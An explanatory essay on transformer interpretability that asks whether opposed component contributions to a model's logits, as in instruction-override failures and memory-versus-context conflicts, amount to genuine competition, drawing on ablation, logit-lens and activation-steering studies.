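# Whether Summed Component Contributions to a Transformer's Logits Amount to Genuine Competition

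## How a transformer adds its parts into one prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT generate text by picking one piece according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the network again. Inside the network, hundreds or thousands of parts each add a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total, and the probabilities depend only on that total. Some of the vectors raise a given word's score and others lower it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, often describe this as competition between the parts. It is less clear whether the parts literally compete or whether "competition" is a metaphor for adding positive and negative numbers.

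*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with an example that shows why people speak of competition. A user asks a model to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris", and the model answers "Paris". In this kind of failure, called an instruction override, the model gives its habitual continuation despite an instruction not to. Rana studied such failures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model, and found that they were more common when the forbidden word was more probable without the instruction. Rana describes one pressure towards the forbidden word and another away from it, and writes that "these pressures compete, and semantic pressure frequently wins".

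Taken at face value, that is a contest the instruction lost. But we can also say that the network computed one set of probabilities, "Paris" had the highest, and there was no second answer for it to beat. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, so it makes sense to start there.

### The residual stream

A model works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. The names of many capital cities take several tokens, and for these Rana's measurements inside the network follow only the first. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Researchers say, without implying any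 purpose, that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

Besides the embedding, a transformer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head carries information from one position to another. At the last position of the France prompt, a head computes a weight for every position so far, and the weights sum to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream. When much of the weight falls on one token, the head "attends to" that token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its length, and applies a simple non-linear function to every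 entry. A second matrix then returns the vector to its original length, and the block adds the result to the stream.

Each layer has a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by one MLP block. Llama-2-7b, an older model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,057 components in the model, made up of these 1,024 heads, the 32 MLP blocks and the embedding.

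This view of a transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The original description of attention stacks the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one big matrix, which obscures the heads' separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into blocks, one per head. The product then equals the sum of each head's output multiplied by its own block. The heads of a layer therefore run in parallel and add their results, and the residual stream is the embedding plus everything that components have added since. The paper claims little novelty for the algebra. Its worked examples are toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and it mostly sets aside their normalisation steps. But the identity does not depend on model size, and later researchers have applied it to full-scale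 models.

### From the sum to a word

Three operations turn the finished stream at the last position into probabilities. The final normalisation rescales the vector: in Llama and Qwen models it divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies by a learned gain. Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by it gives each token a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total of the results, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Wang and colleagues write the whole thing in one line:

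next-token distribution = softmax( W_U · norm( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ) )

Here each r is the output of one component at the last position, and *n* is 1,057 for Llama-2-7b. The next-token distribution gives the probability of every possible next token. The software chooses a token only after this distribution has been computed. *Failure by Interference* (2025) names the two usual methods, which are drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) and taking the most probable token. Neither method uses the component outputs again.

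Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes this as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum, which gives each component its own contribution to every logit. Normalisation complicates this a little, because its divisor depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy is to compute the divisor once, from the actual total, and apply it to every term. The contributions then add up exactly, but they share a scale, so removing one component changes the divisor and therefore the contribution of every other component.

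Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the sum on current models using the logit margin, which is the logit of one token minus the logit of a specified rival. The margin is measured in nats, the units of the natural-logarithm scale, so a margin of 2 nats means that the first token is about seven times as probable as the second. In Qwen3-4B, the summed contributions of the embedding, all heads and all MLP blocks, divided by the shared scale, matched the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

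Some recent models no longer use one plain sum. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams, which the network mixes between layers using weights that depend partly on the input. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each component receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, caution that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several. If one freezes the mixing weights at their values for a given prompt, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiments, the final state is again a sum, with every term reweighted. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments above use the plain sum.

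### A worked example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has just three tokens: "Paris", "Lutetia" (the Roman town on the site of Paris) and "unknown". The prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". Three parts write to the stream. A recall part raises "Paris", a suppression part lowers it, and a third part raises "Lutetia". With the normalisation set aside, their contributions to the logits are these:

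| | Paris | Lutetia | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall part | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression part | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third part | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Total (logits) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *e* to the power of the logit | 2.718 | 7.389 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the last row. If the software takes the most probable token, the answer is always "Lutetia". If it samples, the answer is "Paris" about one time in four. Sampling settings can change these odds without changing the network. Rana sampled with "top-p 0.9", which keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 90% of the probability and discards the rest. Here "Lutetia" and "Paris" already cover 91%, so "unknown" is discarded and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.269. A weaker suppression part would make "Paris" the usual answer. With −1 in place of −3, the total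 is (3, 2, 0), and "Paris" gets 0.705.

A second model has only two parts. One adds (+1, 0, 0) to the logits, mildly favouring "Paris", and the other adds (0, +2, 0), more strongly favouring "Lutetia". Neither part lowers the logit for "Paris". The total is again (1, 2, 0), so the probabilities are again 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. A user could not tell the two models apart by sampling answers to this prompt, however many they collected.

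Even in the second model, "Paris" loses probability to "Lutetia". With the first part alone, the logits are (1, 0, 0) and "Paris" has a probability of 0.576. Adding the second part lowers this to 0.245, although that part contributes nothing to the "Paris" logit. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. A fall in a word's probability is therefore poor evidence that anything in the network acted against that word.

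Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A part that writes (−2, 0, −2) therefore has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as one that writes (0, +2, 0). We can't tell from the probabilities whether such a part "raises Lutetia" or "lowers the other two." This is one reason to work with margins, which the added constant doesn't change either.

The difference between the two models is also clearer in terms of margins. Opposed contributions are component outputs that push the same logit, or the same logit margin, in opposite directions. On the margin between "Paris" and "unknown", the first model has +4 from one part and −3 from another, while the second has only a single +1. On the margin between "Paris" and "Lutetia", this contrast disappears because the second model also has opposed contributions, +1 from one part and −2 from the other. Any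 model in which two parts favour different words will have opposed contributions on the margin between those words, so this weaker kind of opposition is common and we learn very little from finding it.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a very small transformer that is close to the first model. It has one layer and two heads, and when given a sentence that names two people, one of them twice, it predicts the other. One head adds signal and the other lowers the wrong name's logit, which roughly cancels out in the total. The second is a suppression head, an attention head whose output lowers the logit of a token it attends to. It also raises the right name's logit somewhat, so even with two heads the roles are not fully separate.

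### Looking at the parts and changing them

Four methods supply most of the evidence about what components do. Two of them only observe.

Direct logit attribution calculates a component's contribution to a token's logit by projecting the component's output onto that token's row of the unembedding matrix. In the example, this gives the first three rows of the table. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's contribution further, by the token the information came from, which could show how much of a head's −3 came from the word "Paris" in the prohibition. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split to compare whole stretches of a prompt when instructions conflict. The method has known errors, and there are other ways to split a logit than by component.

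The logit lens applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and softmax to the running total in the stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the parts in the example write in the order of the table, the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.965 after the recall part, 0.576 after the suppression part and 0.245 at the end. In the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Rana found the expected answers near zero probability through layer 21, with all of the rise coming in the last six layers. These intermediate values are what the output would have been if the network had stopped at that layer. They don't show that the model first decided to say "Paris" and then changed its mind.

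The other two methods, ablation and activation patching, intervene on the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Gao and Gao use the second kind, mean-ablation, which removes the prompt-specific part of the component's output and leaves its typical output in place. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Rana ran each question with and without the prohibition, then copied the stream at a single layer from the run without it into the run with it. If the forbidden word's probability rises sharply, the stream at that layer was carrying the prohibition's effect.

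Interventions can distinguish the two models, although sampling could not. Ablating the suppression part of the first model changes the logits to (4, 2, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.867. In the second model, no ablation can raise that probability above 0.576. The two models give the same output on this prompt, but the opposed contributions in the first make a large difference when a part fails or when a new prompt changes only one part.

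### Each part depends on earlier parts

In a real transformer, most parts depend on the output of earlier parts, although the table makes them look independent. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the sum in a form that shows this dependence. Each head's term is a function of the stream after the previous layer, and each MLP block's term is a function of the stream after the heads in its own layer have added their outputs. When Elhage and colleagues call heads "independent", they mean heads within the same layer. Their paper is largely about how heads in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

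An induction head searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each position with the token before it. Judging that earlier head by its direct effect on the logits would miss its purpose. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) calls a component's effect on the output through later components an indirect contribution. Direct logit attribution leaves this out by design, and so does the "first-order" patching that Wang and colleagues used on Llama-2, which swapped a component's term in the final sum and held all the other terms fixed.

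Suppose the suppression part in the example reads how strongly the stream favors "Paris" and writes minus three quarters of that amount, instead of a fixed −3. On the original prompt, recall still writes +4 and suppression still writes −3. If we then ablate the recall part, subtracting its row from the table predicts logits of (−3, 2, 0) and a probability of 0.006 for "Paris". In the actual network, the suppression part now reads zero and writes zero, so the logits are (0, 2, 0) and "Paris" gets a probability of 0.107, about eighteen times the prediction. In this model, the suppression part looks more like a correction to the recall part than an opponent of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in real models, where some heads and MLP neurons seem to clear earlier information by reading it in and writing its negative.

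Gao and Gao measured the same dependence in a working model. They gave Qwen3-4B twelve sentences with made-up labels (for example, "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after complaints) and a thirteenth sentence to label. The margin for the right label averaged 0.68 nats. By direct attribution, attention heads in the last six layers supplied 0.66 of it and heads in layers 21 to 29 only 0.14, while the late MLP blocks subtracted 0.11. The heads in layers 21 to 29 matter more than their direct share suggests, because they include "reader" heads that match the new sentence against the old ones and fetch the fitting label. The later heads mostly copy what the readers have put into the stream. When Gao and Gao ablated twenty readers together, the margin fell by 0.74 nats, which is about the size of the whole average margin.

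## The view that one distribution leaves nothing to override

However much a transformer's components depend on one another, their outputs at the last position are added together, and the total gives a single next-token distribution. On a deflationary view, "override" is therefore the wrong word, because when the model answers "Paris" despite the prohibition, there was no earlier decision to obey that the habit could have set aside.

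### The argument in steps

The premises of this argument turn up separately in the literature, but no author seems to have put them together, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. For a given text, the model computes one next-token distribution.
2. A component affects that distribution only through the vector it adds to the residual stream.
3. No component has the authority to set the output, meaning the power to fix it whatever the other components write.
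4. One thing overrides another only by using such authority against it.
5. So when a model computes a next-token distribution, no component overrides anything.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4. Steps 1 and 2 make step 3 believable by ruling out both a second answer held elsewhere in the network and a private channel to the output.

Step 1 has the clearest support. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wrote that every application of a language model is built around a model that only generates statistically likely continuations. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines the bare model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. But Shanahan wrote the later note to disown a reductionist reading of the earlier paper. He accepts step 1 but not the argument, since he would now say that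 many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

Step 3 resembles an argument from computer security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no built-in line between instructions and data. If a prohibition enters the network as ordinary text, it is hard to see where it would get any special authority. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a similar point about training: the next-token objective treats both a description of how to multiply and a finished multiplication as text to predict. But it also reports that Llama-2-7b-chat stores the two kinds of knowledge in separate regions of its internal space. A network can evidently learn a distinction that its training objective doesn't make, so the objective alone can't establish step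 3.

Step 3 also doesn't follow from the fact that components only add. A shareholder with 51% of the votes decides every motion, even though the company only adds her votes to the rest. A component whose vector was always much larger than the others' would be in the same position. A component can also exert control less directly, because what it adds can change what later components write. If a transformer contains a controller, a part that monitors and regulates other parts, it too works by adding vectors, because components have no other way to act. Whether there is one depends on the particular trained network and can't be inferred from the architecture.

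Step 4 is doubtful as an account of what "override" means. The United States Congress can override a president's veto by counting votes, though no member has the authority to set the result. The vote is an override because it displaces a decision that already stood. The argument works better if step 4 defines overriding this way, and it then no longer needs step 3. While the network is computing a next-token distribution, it has not yet given an answer that could be displaced. (The readings that a logit lens gives at middle layers don't count, since the network never outputs them.) With this change, the conclusion covers only one token at a time.

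### Conflict without an umpire

Even if nothing overrides anything, it doesn't follow that nothing conflicts with anything. That inference needs a further premise, roughly that two things conflict only if one of them, or a third party, has the authority to settle the matter, and this premise looks false.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), compared contrary motives to lawyers who plead opposite sides of a case. The judge decides the case, so a win for one side doesn't prove that its lawyer was the more powerful pleader. Reid was arguing against philosophers who treated a person as a balance, with motives as the weights in the pans. He thought that people have such a judge in their power of self-control but that the lower animals don't, so in them only a stronger contrary appetite can overcome an appetite. A dog that is hungry and also afraid of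 the person holding the food is still pulled both ways, even if, as Reid thought, it cannot overrule its hunger.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a case from evolutionary biology that involves no minds. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that spread by getting themselves copied, even when the copying disrupts the genome they sit in. Selection on genes favours more copies, while selection on genomes favours keeping the whole genome in working order. The paper calls these selection pressures conflicting, although nothing arbitrates between them.

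A deflationist can object that hunger is a drive towards food and that selection favours copying, whereas a vector that lowers the logit for "Paris" is just a list of numbers. This is a serious but separate objection, because what a part must be like to count as a party to a conflict does not depend on how many distributions there are.

Reid's second complaint also applies to language models. If we measure a motive's strength only by whether it wins, then the claim that the strongest motive always wins is true by definition. Talk of a "stronger pressure" inside a transformer risks the same circularity, because the logits are sums and the larger side prevails by arithmetic. Rana's finding about forbidden words is not circular, because Rana measured the pull towards each word in a separate run without the prohibition, and that measure could have failed to predict anything.

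### One output from several processes

A single output can have more than one process behind it, and part of the argument's appeal comes from assuming otherwise. Suppose a committee of nine carries a motion by one vote. The count could have been five to four, or one to nil with eight abstentions. The committee was divided only in the first case, though the outcome was the same in both and no member had the authority to override the others in either.

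A balance illustrates the same point. Its beam is level when both pans are empty and also when each holds two kilograms. Removing the weight from one loaded pan tips the beam, which reveals the difference, much as ablation distinguished the two toy models that gave identical probabilities. This comparison assumes that the two downward forces on the loaded beam are real, but the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has denied that such component forces exist.

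The comparisons show that we have to look inside a transformer to find out whether it contains conflict, because a single output could occur with or without it. Neither comparison proves that the conflict is there. Committee members have opinions before they vote, and we call a committee divided more because of those opinions than because of the tally. The weights in one pan of a scale press down equally hard whatever the other pan holds, whereas a transformer's later components may write something quite different when an earlier one changes.

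The deflationist might still say that "it computed one distribution" is the real explanation and that talk of opposed parts adds nothing. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss whether language models have minds, but their test for debunking explanations is general. The debunking explanation must compete with the one it is meant to replace, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other, and it must also be the better of the two. They note that most people accept both a neurophysiological and a psychological explanation of the same human action. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the corresponding mistake of denying that a system could model some capacity because its operations are merely linear algebra or next-token prediction.

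The one-distribution explanation fails the requirement of competition, because the model computes one distribution on every forward pass, including the many in which some components raise a logit that others lower. It does little better on the second requirement, because it applies equally to prompts on which the model obeys and prompts on which it doesn't. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber illustrate the problem with two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, and that fact alone doesn't clearly explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg.

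But a more modest deflationary position survives all this. Someone who holds it accepts that the contributions are opposed and that they explain what happens under ablation, but doesn't call them a conflict. The description "some terms are positive and others are negative" predicts every ablation result that "the parts conflict" predicts, with fewer commitments. To defeat this position, one would have to show that calling the contributions a conflict predicts something further.

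### Resistance to steering

A controller inside a working model would be direct evidence against step 3. The best candidate so far comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during generation to push the text towards some topic. McKenzie and colleagues steered models away from the user's question and looked for cases in which the model returned to it while the steering was still on.

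They took their steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the stream's vectors as sums of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents track a recognisable topic. The researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, and added a latent unrelated to the question at every generated token. They tuned each latent's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and marked a new one wherever the text explicitly started over.

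In one example, the question was how to calculate probability, and the latent concerned positions of the human body. Llama-3.3-70B began by explaining how probability depends on whether you are standing or sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a more ordinary explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

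Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt scored higher than the first. This 3.8% is the headline success rate, and it includes partial recoveries. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1%. Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 responses, so the steering set off the restarts.

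McKenzie and colleagues looked for the cause by pairing questions with the right answers and with answers to other questions, then searching for latents that were more active in one case than in the other. They found 26. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%, and the success rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of first attempts barely changed. Zeroing random latents with similar activity instead raised the success rate slightly, to 4.2%. So these particular latents help cause the restarts.

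It is much less clear that the latents amount to a controller. About three quarters of the restarts still happened without them. The latents are also varied. According to their automatic labels, which are unreliable, the three that respond most strongly to off-topic text relate to transitions into technical definitions, acknowledgements sections and document formatting. The team first called the set "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after comments from reviewers. Eight of the 26 are more active on text that stays on topic, though for several the difference is close to zero.

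In a further check on 20 new questions, zeroing only the latents that respond to off-topic text lowered the success rate, as one would expect of detectors, but so did zeroing only the other eight. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that those eight might play an inhibitory or gating role. I would not treat this result as evidence either way, because each condition had about 240 responses, and the rates correspond to roughly twelve successful recoveries without ablation and seven to nine with it.

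The ablation method also fits the deflationary picture, because it subtracts a latent's current contribution from the residual stream and so treats the latent as one more term in the sum. This doesn't settle the matter, since a controller would have to act through the same sum. To tell the difference, researchers would need to trace what later components read from these latents and whether it changes what those components write. McKenzie and colleagues leave that tracing to future work and do not claim a "clean monitoring circuit". On present evidence, the 26 latents look more like further contributors than a controller, and step 3 still stands, at least for this model.

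Two further experiments bear on whether self-correction requires an internal monitor. In one, the researchers gave the same model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own reply, then let it continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The steered model's correction rate is somewhat low because the selection left out answers that had corrected themselves early. Still, off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. In the other experiment, adding an instruction to the prompt to stop and get back on track raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

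The other experiment tested what keeps the model on topic after a restart while steering continues. Across 447 recoveries, steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered text that followed an on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4, and the text the model had written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms, or both. Selection may also have contributed, because a recovery, by their definition, requires the later attempt to score higher than the first.

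Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, compares the recovery to a system that drifts back to a stable state after a push, but grants that the model's usual distribution may simply be taking effect again. To distinguish the two, Kelly proposes measuring how strong a steering vector must be to push a model into a pattern of behaviour, and how strong to push it out again. If each token depends only on the text so far, the two strengths should be about equal. A stable state should be harder to leave than to enter, and the model should leave it abruptly. Kelly reports no measurements.

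### Answers longer than one token

The restarts raise a different difficulty for the deflationary view, one that doesn't depend on finding a controller. Shanahan separates the bare model from the sampling loop that produces whole answers. An answer of 200 tokens comes from 200 distributions. Step 1 is true of each distribution but doesn't describe how they relate. A model can write "Paris", then apologise for using the forbidden word and offer "the city on the Seine" instead, without violating any step of the argument.

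The generation loop cannot take a token back. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that critics have often blamed the failures of next-token models on this inability to backtrack. But later text can withdraw an earlier answer, as a speaker withdraws a remark. The earlier answer stood until the later text displaced it, so this is an override in the same sense as when Congress overrides a veto. The whole network produces the later text, so no single component needs authority over the rest.

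Models that reason in writing before they answer provide clearer cases of overriding, because the draft contains the discarded version. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task that required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words, found one with eleven where it needed ten, and revised. Its final answer still missed, with counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so overriding a draft evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the instruction. Llama 405B met the requirement without drafting, by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

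A deflationist can correctly reply that all of this is still one function applied again and again to a growing text. The prefilling experiment supports this, since having the off-topic words in its context was enough to make the model start over. But a model can still reverse an earlier answer this way, just as a committee can reverse last month's decision using the same voting procedure. For the question about the capital of France, whether the model overrides anything depends on where the forbidden word appears. If "Paris" is the first token the model produces, there is no earlier answer to override. If the model first drafts a reply that avoids the word and then answers "Paris" anyway, it has set aside an answer that complied.

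## The view that opposed contributions are rival mechanisms

Some interpretability researchers think opposed contributions come from competing mechanisms, a view that predicts more than the modest deflationary position. On their account, when a prompt contains a false statement, one mechanism copies the false answer from the prompt and a separate one recalls the fact from training. Each would produce its own answer if the other were absent, and the output depends on which one wins.

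### Memory against context

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave an early version of the view in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They wrote that memorised facts and statements in the prompt "can disagree, causing competition within the model". They mainly tested the open model Pythia-1.4b, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Across 62,992 such prompts, the model gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the city in the prompt 26% of the time.

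Yu and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the margin between the two cities and found a "memory head" that favours Warsaw and an "in-context head" that favours London. When they multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, answers from the prompt rose to 86.2% and memorised answers fell to 4%.

That is a large effect for one head out of 384. But a factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution rather than removing it, so the head now pushes against Warsaw, and the result doesn't show what the copying parts would do on their own. The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43% to about 50%. The head's weights favour geographical words in general, and the same settings failed on COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts about many subjects, where both kinds of answer became rarer. So the "memory head" seems to supply place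 names, which is a much narrower role than recalling facts.

Other researchers have adopted this view. According to *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), memory heads and context heads in the later layers cause conflict when inconsistent flows of information merge, and pruning one set steers the model towards the source used by the other. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) applies the design to models that also take images. One of these models, LLaVA-NeXT, gave "moon" a probability of 78% as the completion of "The wolf is howling at the". When a conflicting image was added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely completion, at 26%.

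### The iPhone experiment

The thesis takes its name from *Competition of Mechanisms*, in which Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set out to trace how one mechanism "becomes dominant in the final prediction". A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which copying completes with "Google" and recall with "Apple". They built 10,000 prompts of this form from COUNTERFACT for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Every answer had to be a single token.

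For each block and each head, they computed a logit margin:

Δ = contribution to the copied word − contribution to the fact

A positive Δ favours "Google", and a negative one favours "Apple". At the output of GPT-2 small, the copied word beat the fact on 96% of the prompts. The first five layers contributed almost nothing to this margin, and in the later layers the attention heads contributed more than the MLP blocks. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the copied word. Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) and L11H10, supplied 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions in the network.

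Ortu and colleagues then intervened on these two heads. Ablating both lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied each head's attention weight from the last position to the copied word by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. This changed two of the 33,264 attention values that GPT-2 small computes. In Pythia-6.9B, the same boost to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

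On its face, this strongly supports the view. If the output depends on the relative strength of two mechanisms, weakening one should make its answer rarer and strengthening it should make its answer more common, and both happened.

### Heads that push a word down

The trouble is in what the two "factual" heads do. One would expect a head that supports "Apple" to read from "iPhone" and raise the logit for "Apple". Ortu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that both heads attend mainly to "Google". Their contributions to the copied word's logit, −1.13 and −1.05, are the lowest of any heads in the network. Their contributions to the fact's logit are below the average for their layers. They favour "Apple" only because lowering "Google" leaves "Apple" better placed. (Whether pushing one word down really differs from pushing all the others up is a further problem.)

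"Two mechanisms voting for different words" is therefore a poor description of these heads. The logit for "Google" receives opposed contributions of the stronger kind, since some heads raise it and L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. The logit for "Apple" comes from elsewhere. In the second sentence of the prompt, the first MLP block already raises the fact's average logit at the subject ("iPhone") from 0.9 to 1.93, and by the last layer both words have logits of around 15. The model therefore performs at least three functions here, which are copying, recall and suppression. The suppression heads oppose copying, and lowering the leading word's logit makes whichever word is second relatively more likely, but that doesn't make these heads part of recall.

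In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by strengthening the same heads on true prompts. This should make correct answers rarer if the heads suppress copying in general, but do no harm if they suppress words that the model treats as false. The team replaced each false statement with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, correct answers fell below 90% when the heads were strengthened by a factor of five and below 70% with a factor of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a factor of ten, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

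This result counts against the thesis in a way the original experiment could not. When the prompt states the truth, copying and recall both favor "Apple", so the supposed rivals do not conflict, yet the suppression heads still contribute negatively to its logit.

The heads' effect on the original prompts is nonetheless real. When Campregher and colleagues set only the heads' attention to the copied word to zero, factual answers fell from 412 in 10,000 to 65, almost the same fall as Ortu and colleagues found. When they instead boosted randomly chosen heads in the same layers by factors of up to ten, GPT-2 small mostly went on copying, so the rise in factual answers depends on these particular heads.

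### Whether each mechanism would answer alone

The view also holds that each mechanism would give its own answer without the other. For recall, this is easy to check by removing the false sentence and seeing what the model answers. Ortu and colleagues reported keeping only facts that the model completes correctly in that case. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reran the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that the filter had not worked as described. Without the false sentence, the fact was the model's top answer on 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, but on only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small.

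Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the prompts, filtered them again and still reproduced the main findings. On 6,098 clean prompts for GPT-2 small, the fivefold boost raised factual answers by 2,418, from 304 to 2,722, and reduced copied answers by 2,617. On these prompts, the fact therefore replaced nearly every copied word that the boost removed, as the rival-mechanisms view predicts. (Dotsinski and colleagues call this boost an "ablation", which is confusing, because ablating the heads in the usual sense makes factual answers rarer.)

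Many of these facts require little recall, however. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the original GPT-2 prompts have the answer in the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the attention boosted tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the fact nor the copied word. Much of what looks like recall in GPT-2 small could be copying from a different place in the prompt. The evidence for recall is stronger in Pythia-6.9B. Only 28.6% of its prompts have the answer in the subject's name, and the gap between prompts with and without it is much smaller. Boosting also raised factual answers on the prompts without it from about 30% to about 40%.

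Dotsinski and colleagues also rewrote the second sentence as a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With no intervention at all, GPT-2 small now gave the fact on 2,158 of 4,329 prompts, or 49.8%, about as often as the boost had achieved on the original wording. Adding the boost changed the answers as follows:

| GPT-2 small, question prompts | Fact | Copied word | Neither |
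|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Attention multiplied by five | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The boost removed almost 2,000 copied answers but added only 593 factual ones. The published table gives 94% factual after the boost because it leaves out answers that were neither the factual nor the copied word; over all the prompts, the figure is 64%. The filtering kept only questions the model could answer correctly without the false statement, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the shortfall. A fivefold boost may be too strong here. Campregher and colleagues found that a factor of ten worked better than five when the two sentences of a prompt had the same structure, and five worked better when the structures differed. Still, boosting heads that promoted the factual answer would not have produced so many answers that were neither word.

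In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) give better evidence that both answers can be available at once. They kept only questions on which a model could give either answer, depending on the context. They then steered the model with a single vector, computed from the difference between its internal states when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and in a relevant one. Given a misleading but authoritative sentence, Google's Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer. Adding 30 times the vector at the false word brought the true answer back on up to 66% of the questions in one benchmark. A smaller model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, reached only 25%.

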